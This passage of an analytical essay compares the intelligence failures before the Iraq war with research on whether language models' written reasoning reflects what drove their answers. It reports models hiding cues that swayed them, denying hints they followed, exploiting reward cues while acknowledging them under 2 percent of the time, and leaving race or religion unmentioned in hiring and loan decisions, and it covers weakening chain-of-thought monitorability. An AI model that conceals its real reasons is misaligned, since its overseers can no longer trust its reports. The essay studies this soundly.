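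The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of Iraq's other purchases, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. A reader who saw that most agencies agreed could not tell that one rejected the evidence another depended on. One Energy analyst told the commission that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, although the analysts also said nobody had pressured them, even indirectly. This suggests that the department was more cautious about dissenting on the larger question than on the technical one.

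### The mobile laboratories

The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let Americans question him. The agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable.

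Analysts grew more confident as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that production was continuing, and a year later the estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

Doubts about Curveball did not appear in the estimate, even as a dissent. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive them. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators. The CIA division chief who dealt with the service questioning Curveball said that its representative warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be making things up.

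At a meeting on December 19, an officer from that division argued with a CIA weapons analyst about whether to trust Curveball. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst as the expert and wrote a summary that played down the officer's doubts. The CIA's director and deputy director later said that nobody had warned them that Curveball might be a fabricator. The WMD Commission could not fully resolve the conflicting accounts, but it found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

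Powell told the United Nations that four sources supported the claim. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in a May 2002 notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report. Two others had supplied far less information than Curveball, the fourth. State Department analysts marked 38 items in a draft of the speech as weak or unsubstantiated, and Powell's team removed or corrected 28 of them, so the preparation was not simply for show. But the team could not act on doubts that the CIA had not passed on to them.

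The day before the speech, the only American official to have met Curveball emailed a manager on the CIA's Iraq task force to object. The manager invited him to discuss it, but wrote that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said". The manager later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had formed this impression from newspapers and had not spoken to policymakers. His reply is therefore poor evidence of what Bush had decided, but it shows that someone responsible for the intelligence no longer expected it to affect whether the war happened.

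After the invasion, American troops found two trailers, and on May 29, 2003, Bush announced that the United States had found the weapons of mass destruction. Warrick revealed in *Bush's WMD claim belied report* that experts sent to inspect the trailers had already rejected the claim. They reported to Washington on May 27, according to CBS News. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004. Some of its analysts told the commission that managers had moved slowly partly because they worried about how a retreat would look to their superiors and the administration. The evidence that politics delayed the correction is therefore more direct than the evidence that it produced the original error.

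### How the public versions became more certain

The public version of the American estimate presented several judgments as facts. In the classified version, the agencies wrote, "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents". The public version omits "We judge that", along with the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile.

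Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer in charge of the paper, had told its drafter in May to avoid "we" because the government might publish it without naming an author. This is a plausible innocent explanation for part of the change. But the Senate committee found a similar paper from 1998 that used words such as "apparently" and "probably" to express uncertainty without "we". The instruction also cannot explain why the public paper added that Iraq could use biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", a phrase missing from the corresponding classified judgment.

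Something similar happened in Britain. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had written cautiously pessimistic assessments to help the armed forces plan for the worst. Officials then reused them in a dossier meant to persuade the public. A review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the dossier left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence. He considered this a serious weakness (RFE/RL, 2004). The dossier also claimed that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler concluded that this claim was unclear and should not have appeared in that form.

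### What the inquiries examined

| Inquiry | Pressure on the assessments | The decision to go to war | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | Found no evidence that officials tried to make analysts change their judgments about weapons | Made no finding | Whether intelligence supported officials' public statements, which it postponed |
| Butler, 2004 | Found no deliberate distortion by politicians | Found that Britain's move towards stronger action in spring 2002 did not result from new intelligence | Whether going to war was right |
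| Silberman-Robb, 2005 | Found that no analyst changed a judgment because of political pressure | Made no finding | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Did not reopen the question | Found that statements about weapons mostly matched the intelligence but hid disagreements, while claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not match it | Whether the intelligence had persuaded the officials who cited it |
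| Chilcot, 2016 | Found no evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the dossier | Found that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options | Whether the war was legal, which it left to an international court |

None of the American inquiries investigated when or why Bush decided to invade. Media Matters for America (2006) quotes the Silberman-Robb commission's statement that "we were not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence". The White House refused to show the Senate committee the president's daily intelligence briefs. The commission did see the briefs' articles on Iraq's weapons, and found that they shared many of the estimate's flaws, with alarming headlines and little acknowledgment of doubt.

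Sir John Chilcot's inquiry was much broader, covering British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009. It concluded that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", according to JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016). It also published a note Blair sent Bush on July 28, 2002, five days after the Downing Street meeting, which began "I will be with you, whatever." Blair then listed difficulties and conditions, so historians disagree about how firm the promise was. In The Irish Times' *Chilcot report*, Blair replies that he acted in good faith.

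### Pressure or honest error?

The findings that analysts were not pressured rest mainly on interviews in which they said nobody had made them change a judgment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an analyst who bent to pressure has reason to deny it and may not have noticed it. Lord Hutton, a judge who had investigated the death of a British weapons expert, thought that suggestions from Blair's staff may have "subconsciously influenced" the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, according to Peter Hennessy's account for the British Academy.

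Three Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed with its finding on pressure. Jessica Mathews of the Carnegie Endowment (2004) asked what else could explain why the assessments became so much more alarming in 2002. But analysts were already raising their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA had decided that the tubes were for centrifuges before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pressure in 2002 may explain some of the added certainty, but it cannot explain how the two main errors began.

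In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the intelligence errors came mostly from plausible inference. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and obstructed inspectors, so analysts could reasonably suppose that it was still hiding something. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war thought so too. Jervis believed that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but not reversed their conclusion.

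He also pointed to the claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. Officials wanted evidence of this at least as much, but the CIA did not endorse it. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate committee that people there knew which conclusions Pentagon officials would welcome, but he thought none of his colleagues had changed their assessments of the link. The comparison is good evidence that analysts could resist pressure, but resisting was easier where they disagreed with the officials. They already believed Iraq had the weapons, so pressure only had to discourage them from looking for mistakes.

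In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which leaders tell analysts what to conclude or replace those who disagree, from indirect politicization, in which leaders let analysts know which conclusions they would welcome. Rovner thinks leaders are most tempted to do either after publicly committing to a controversial policy, because the intelligence agencies' support makes the policy look well founded. Meyer and Rowan would call this a search for legitimacy.

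The inquiries found strong evidence against direct pressure on analysts over Iraq's weapons, but they did not rule out indirect pressure. The WMD Commission accepted that some analysts felt challenges to the prevailing view would be unwelcome. Slate's *The Big Idea* accused the commission of avoiding the problem by defining politicization too narrowly. The commission had also used a broader definition, which included analysts skewing their work to please policymakers without being asked, and found no evidence of that either. A survey in April 2004 suggests that this climate was not specific to Iraq. In the CIA's weapons centre, 17 percent of analysts said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the agency's analysis directorate.

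A dispute in 2025 involved more direct pressure. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans, claiming that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. American intelligence agencies had judged that it probably was not. According to emails that The New York Times reported in May, Joe Kent, a senior aide to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked analysts to reconsider that judgment, and then to rewrite the new assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The analysts kept their central conclusion. Gabbard later dismissed the two officials who led the council that had produced the assessment, and her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. The administration continued to defend the deportations without the agencies' support.

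### Did the assessments cause the war?

In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, a 2006 article in Foreign Affairs, Pillar argued that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He believed its real aim was to shake up the politics of the Middle East, and said it went to war without asking for a strategic assessment of any aspect of Iraq. Pillar's office also told the Silberman-Robb commission that analysts could hardly have reached a different conclusion about the weapons from the intelligence they had. The two views are consistent, because the analysts could have believed their conclusion even if it was not what moved the president.

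The dates support Pillar, and so does the administration's response to the inspectors. By early 2003 the inspectors had visited many suspected sites without finding the weapons, and the nuclear inspectors had rejected the CIA's explanation of the tubes. If the decision had depended on the assessments, we would expect the administration to have asked for a new one before invading, but it did not.

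But the October estimate was only one way intelligence reached the president. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators that he saw Bush six mornings a week. These briefings could have convinced Bush that Iraq had weapons long before anyone wrote the estimate, and he might not have invaded without that belief. In that case, his belief about the weapons was an operative reason for the invasion even though the estimate was not. Pillar was well placed to see what policymakers asked the agencies for, but less able to know what Bush was thinking.

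The evidence that most analysts believed their main conclusions is therefore stronger than the evidence that those conclusions made no difference to the war. Hundreds of interviews and the analysts' private messages show what they believed, and Curveball's defenders argued for him in meetings they had no reason to expect the public to learn about. The evidence about the American decision is a suggestive sequence of events and the opinions of people who were not present when it was made.

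The answer may also differ between the American and British governments. At the Downing Street meeting, the attorney general advised that a desire for regime change was not a legal basis for war, and Blair said it would make a big difference politically and legally if Saddam refused to admit inspectors. Without a claim about weapons, Bush might still have invaded for other reasons, but Blair would have had much more trouble taking Britain into the war.

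## Do an AI system's written reasons explain its choices?

Researchers can give a language model the same problem twice, with one sentence changed, and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can rerun the decision to invade Iraq with different intelligence in this way. Researchers have run such tests many thousands of times and checked whether the models' written reasons mention what changed the answer.

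### Reasons before and after an answer

Suppose the transport office lets an AI agent choose between Arden and Bexley. The agent's prompt (the text it works from) contains both bids, the scoring rules and an email from the director praising Arden's engineers. The agent writes a chain of thought comparing the bids and then names Arden. A month later the council asks why, and the agent writes an explanation.

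The model writes its explanation after making the choice, so the explanation can't have affected it. The model processes the bids, the email and its own earlier answer, and writes something that fits them. The analyst who filled in the April scoring sheet was in much the same position. A different model could write an equally convincing explanation from the same file.

The chain of thought comes before the choice, so it can affect the choice. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and what the model has already written. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, so the director's email could tip the choice towards Arden without affecting the written reasoning. Or the email could affect the reasoning, so that the agent dwells on Arden's strengths and then chooses Arden because of that one-sided comparison. Either way, the council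 could read the whole chain of thought without learning that the email mattered.

### Adding a cue

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning cites the cue as a reason.

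Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), some of their cues attributed an answer to an authority, while others put the correct answers to example questions in a predictable position. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six types of cue on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's summary of the paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 percent of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for answers that exploited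 a cue, they used it more but acknowledged it less than 2 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although their answers followed it.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues. One cue only changed the order of the options, and it rarely worked. The table shows the other five, assuming each cue points to option C.

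| What the prompt told the model | Answers that switched to C | Share in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor thought the answer was C | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected C | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got C from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

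The overall rate was about 70 percent, but it ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of cue could matter more than the model. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, acknowledged the grading system in 96 percent of cases and the professor in only 24 percent.

These rates depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit cues, possible changes to the model, and a more generous judge. The judge was itself a language model, and when Young used a different method to judge the same responses, Qwen3.5-27B's overall rate rose from 68 to 99 percent. Some answers may also have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. This would matter most for the cue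 about an earlier conversation, which changed the fewest answers and had the lowest rate.

The models acknowledged cues that involved breaking rules more often than cues that involved social pressure. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use chains of thought to oversee an organization, because an agent in the transport office will often read the director's opinion but will seldom come across a stolen answer key.

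Models' final answers also leave out things that their chains of thought mention. Young found words connected with the cue in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 10,506 cases where a cue changed the answer, models acknowledged the cue only in their reasoning 55.4 percent of the time and in neither place 11.8 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from the task, since Young's prompts asked the models to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them. But an organization that files the answer and deletes the chain of thought would still lose most of the acknowledgments.

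### Hiring, loans and university admissions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on a hiring task, which is closer to the decisions organizations usually make than multiple-choice questions are. The models read real résumés of information technology workers and decided whom to interview. Karvonen and Marks changed the names so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white applicant, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

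With simple prompts, the warnings worked, and interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points in four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

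When three leading commercial models screened applicants for a job at Meta and answered only yes or no, they favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them too, and neither method found any mention of either. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where it was 10 to 11 points more likely to interview Black and female applicants. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but neither appeared as a factor in the reasoning.

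These pairs of résumés are more closely matched than any comparator a dismissed employee could find. Still, almost any small change in wording might reverse the decision on a borderline résumé, so race or gender need not have caused all 63 reversals. The overall gap in interview rates is better evidence that they affected decisions. Karvonen and Marks also tested the cause directly in the open-weight models. In the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, they found patterns that differed with the applicant's race or gender. When they shifted these patterns to a neutral midpoint, the gaps fell below 2.5 points. The models' internal representation of race and gender therefore affected their decisions.

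Karvonen and Marks knew which factors they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that nobody has thought of in advance:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as a formal tone.
2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less.
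3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The feature counts as an unstated factor if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

They tried this on seven models. The table gives the difference that each unstated factor made to the acceptance rate.

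| Decision | Unstated factor in the applicant's favour | Models affected | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Being a woman | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Job interview | A name or affiliation associated with Black people | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Job interview | Speaking Spanish, which the job did not require | 1 | 4 |
| Loan | Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Loan | Good English | 3 | 2 to 5 |
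| Loan | A formal tone | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Loan | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| University place | Being a woman | 3 | 3 to 6 |
| University place | Belonging to a racial minority | 4 | 3 to 6 |

Two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debt that was too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debt. A bank manager who read either file alone would have found an ordinary financial reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

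A difference of 3.7 points is about 90 loans in 2,500. Religion probably didn't change most of the decisions, so most of the files omitted nothing important about it. As with hiring statistics in discrimination cases, the pattern can be clear even if nobody can tell which applicants it affected.

The method has weaknesses. Rewriting an application to sound more formal may also change something else about it. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the suggested features for reasons like this, but probably missed some cases. A factor the model didn't mention may also be a legitimate one.

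A model's written reasons can also mention a factor without presenting it as relevant. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models did, but in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts this as a mention and drops the factor from the list, even if it did affect the decision.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

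Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue experiments use too strict a standard. Any readable account of a model's calculations has to leave most of them out, so a chain of thought that omits a cue may be incomplete but still correct about the rest.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the cue in at least 80 percent of the cases where it changed the answer. Then they replaced the chain of thought in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. The text had therefore helped produce those answers, even though it left out the cue. Many other answers stayed the same without the text.

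They also had the models reason about each question many times. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on about 90 percent of the questions, while the other two did so on fewer than 50 percent. When the cue was in tags or marks on the page, extra attempts hardly increased the share of questions where the models mentioned it. The model that reached 90 percent was evidently able to mention the professor, but it often left the professor out of individual attempts.

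Their distinction fits the loan. If the applicant had had no debt, the model would probably not have rejected the application, so the debt was an operative reason. But the applicant's religion may have been one too, since it seems to have changed how much the debt counted. If so, the written reason was true and affected the decision, but it omitted another cause. For the bank, that omission is nearly as bad as a false reason, because the missing cause is the one that would get it into legal trouble.

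### When the writing does the work

The best argument for relying on chains of thought is that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, what it writes is good evidence of how it got the answer. Similarly, most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so their working on paper is good evidence of how they got the result. Young describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much this changed the answer depended heavily on the task.

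If the agent at the transport office calculates what each firm's machines will cost over 15 years, the written calculation probably produced the totals. Choosing between two adequate bids or screening résumés does not require written steps. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is why the reasoning in their experiment could omit so much. Unfortunately, these are often the judgments that principals most want explained. Even a necessary calculation can rest on slanted assumptions, as the bankers' valuations in mergers did.

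Imperfect reasons can still be useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues accept that reading chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend it alongside other safety methods. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitoring that used the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, and that longer chains were usually more informative. Anthropic had found that chains that omitted a cue were longer, but the two studies measured different things. A chain of thought can help someone predict what a model will do even if it leaves out a particular influence.

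Suppose the director's opinion sways 1,000 of the agent's purchases and the agent acknowledges this in a quarter of them. An auditor who reads every chain of thought will find about 250 acknowledgments, enough to reveal the problem. But if a particular file contains no acknowledgment, that tells the auditor little about whether the director's opinion swayed that purchase. Reading more files does not help if the model never mentions the factor, as happened with race and gender in the hiring experiment.

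### More reasoning goes unwritten

Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on tests of models before their release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

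OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published the month before, identified some of the causes. It found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Since developers want models that predict text well, OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for this link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

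The mathematics tests weaken the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require written working. Comparing two bids for ticket machines may already be too easy to require any. But the tests measure only what a model can do without writing. They don't measure how often it leaves out its reasons when it is free to write them, or hidden factors in hiring or lending, and the experiments on those decisions used older models.

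Training might reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The extra training helped in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in other models. But a reason can be informative about an answer without having caused it. The statement that a debt was too high predicts a rejection very well, even if the debt seemed too high because of the applicant's religion.

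### How people explain their own choices

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

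Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their choices and instead infer a plausible reason, such as better fabric, much as an onlooker would. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is also a plausible one. The shoppers' answers resemble the model's explanations of its loan decisions, which gave a sensible financial reason and left out religion.

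But the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, so their answers resemble the agent's explanation to the council more than its chain of thought. A chain of thought may be better evidence than the shoppers' answers because it can be part of how a model reaches its answer.

A model's later explanation of a decision may be worse evidence than a person's. The transport director might misjudge how much the factory visit mattered, but would at least remember going, and the council could ask about it. A model explaining an old decision usually has only the text it receives. If the office has deleted the chain of thought and left the director's email out of the file, the model has no record of the email.

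We also know more about what tends to sway people than about what sways language models. An investigator who suspects a human manager can look for friendships, grudges and money, and in hiring can look for the prejudices that earlier studies have found. In a field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got more replies. Someone who tested language models only for a bias toward white-sounding names would have missed the preference that Karvonen and Marks found.

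## What happens when a justification costs almost nothing to write?

The transport office's analyst might need two days to write a convincing report in favour of Arden. A language model can write one in about a minute, and then write an equally convincing one in favour of Bexley. Until recently, anyone who received a long and careful justification could assume that somebody had worked on it, and courts, employers and councils came to rely on that work as well as on what the justification said.

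### What the work of writing does

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, distinguish three functions that the work of writing can serve. It can provide evidence about the writer, as when a carefully tailored email shows a professor that a student is really interested. It can make the writer think, because people often notice the flaw in an argument when they try to write it down. It can also give a document its standing. In 2022, people who had paid $599 for books supposedly hand-signed by Bob Dylan learned that a machine had signed them. The publisher offered refunds, although the signatures looked just like Dylan's.

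Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use "decoupling" to mean that a text has become separated from the human work that used to produce it. This differs from decoupling in the organizational sense, and either can happen without the other. An analyst who spends two days justifying a choice the director has already made does all the work of writing, but the reasons are still detached from the decision. If the director instead dictates the real reasons to a language model, which turns them into a clear memo, the memo explains the actual decision even though nobody did the usual work of writing it.

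### Why an expensive explanation can be informative

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is harder for people who lack that quality. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson, 2006) applies this idea to judges who take a hard look at a federal agency's reasons. Stephenson argued that a judge can usually see that a record took a lot of work, and that an agency would not do that work for a rule it hardly cared about. This holds even if critics of such review are right that judges often cannot follow the science and that an agency's lawyers can defend almost any decision after the fact.

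In one of Stephenson's examples, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, is considering a limit on a pollutant. The limit would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with each number equally likely. OSHA knows the true number, but the court does not. OSHA thinks the limit is worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives a year, while the court would want it to save 18.

If OSHA issues the rule without much explanation, the court can infer only that the rule would save between 12 and 20 lives. The average of that range is 16, which is too low for the court, so it strikes the rule down. If OSHA instead submits a detailed record, producing it takes resources that the agency values as much as saving four lives. OSHA would not have spent them unless the rule saved at least 16 lives. The average is now 18, so the court upholds the rule even though it did not understand the record.

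We can extend the example by letting a language model reduce the cost of the same record.

| Cost of the record to OSHA, in lives | Fewest lives for which OSHA would bother | Court's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 18 | Upholds the rule |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | Strikes it down |
| 1 | 13 | 16.5 | Strikes it down |
| 0 | 12 | 16 | Strikes it down |

At first, the court may not realize that records have become easy to write. OSHA could then win approval for a rule that saves only 13 lives, because the court would still assume that it saves at least 16. Once the court realizes this, OSHA has to produce a more impressive record to get the same result. Stephenson predicted this in 2006 for agencies that are unusually good at writing records, and concluded that they gain no lasting advantage. But if even the most impressive record takes almost no effort to write, OSHA cannot use one to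 show that a rule would save 19 lives rather than 13, and the court will reject some rules that it would have wanted.

The model depends on the agency and the court sharing some goals. Stephenson also considers an OSHA that values a rule's political benefits, which the court gives no weight. Those benefits could be worth anything from 0 to 20 lives to the agency. If the agency's spending shows that the lives saved and the political benefits are together worth at least 30 lives to it, the court should raise its estimate of the lives saved from 10 to about 17, but it should raise its estimate of the political benefits by the same amount.

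A record that took a lot of work to produce is therefore evidence that an agency wants a rule, but not of why. The effort Wilbur Ross's staff put into the census question showed that he wanted it, but didn't reveal his reason. When justifications take little work to write, readers lose that sign of commitment, though it was never a good test of whether the recorded reason drove the decision.

### Evidence from job applications

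The best evidence that writing becomes a weaker signal when it takes little effort comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, such as building a website, by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post. If an applicant had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere, they set the scores for tailoring to zero.

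Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because applicants who spent more time on their proposals wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job. After language models became common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the applicant would finish. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

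Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The able workers lost work partly because they tended to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the introduction of the website's AI tool on April 19, 2023, using data on 5.8 million bids over eight months. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the paper compares changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters over the same period. Using the tool increased tailoring, measured by keyword overlap between the letter and the job post, by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from access.

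The link between tailoring and getting an employer's reply then fell by 52 percent. The tool may not explain the whole drop, because this is a simple before-and-after comparison and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool came out. Employers also gave 22 percent more weight to an applicant's reputation on the website when deciding whom to contact, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. Because employers could not see who had used the tool, they also discounted tailoring in letters written without it. The link between tailoring and replies fell by 36 percent for those letters, compared with 70 percent for letters written with the tool.

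Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring, in wages or in how many jobs workers completed. This only partly conflicts with the simulation, which also showed only a small drop in total hiring and mostly changed who got the work. The simulation predicted a 5 percent fall in wages, but it assumed that proposals had become worthless, whereas workers used the website's tool for only about 17 percent of letters in the period Cui and colleagues studied. Both papers draw on the same website, so they are not fully independent evidence.

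These results apply only partly to organizations. An employer who trusts a bad proposal ends up with a bad website, which gives them a reason to stop trusting proposals. A city council that mainly wants to see proper procedure, like the outsiders in Meyer and Rowan's account, might keep accepting thick files long after they became easy to produce. Feldman and March described people ordering reports to look competent. That should stop working once everyone knows how easy it is to get a report, but it may work until then.

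Employers on Freelancer.com could also rely on reputation. The council could similarly look at how the office's earlier purchases turned out, which would help it judge the office's competence, but it still would not learn why the office preferred Arden. Honest justifications would probably be discounted, as honest letters were. If the council learns that some departments generate their justifications, it has reason to trust every justification less, including one from a department that argued for weeks over every line.

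### Official reasons that a machine wrote

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of how Google's Gemini could write regulations. According to ProPublica, the presenter said most of the text in preambles, where the department explains its rules, was "word salad" that Gemini could produce. The presenter typed in keywords from a topic the audience suggested, and Gemini wrote something that looked like the notice for a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that the rule itself seemed to be missing. The department had not decided anything about the topic, so any reasons in the notice could not have been the department's.

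The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a later meeting that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and added, "We want good enough." A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Zerzan presented the department as the leader of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this.

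The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations and save 93 percent of the staff hours, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed or final rule.

Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, argues that officials who have a legal duty to give reasons can violate it by letting someone else write them. The argument rests on the second of Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's three jobs, that writing makes the writer think. Judges sometimes find that their first view of a case "doesn't write", meaning that they can't support it when they try to set it out. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling argues that reviewing and editing a machine's draft is not enough to meet the duty either, because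 a busy official who starts from a finished draft will be tempted to accept its framing of the problem.

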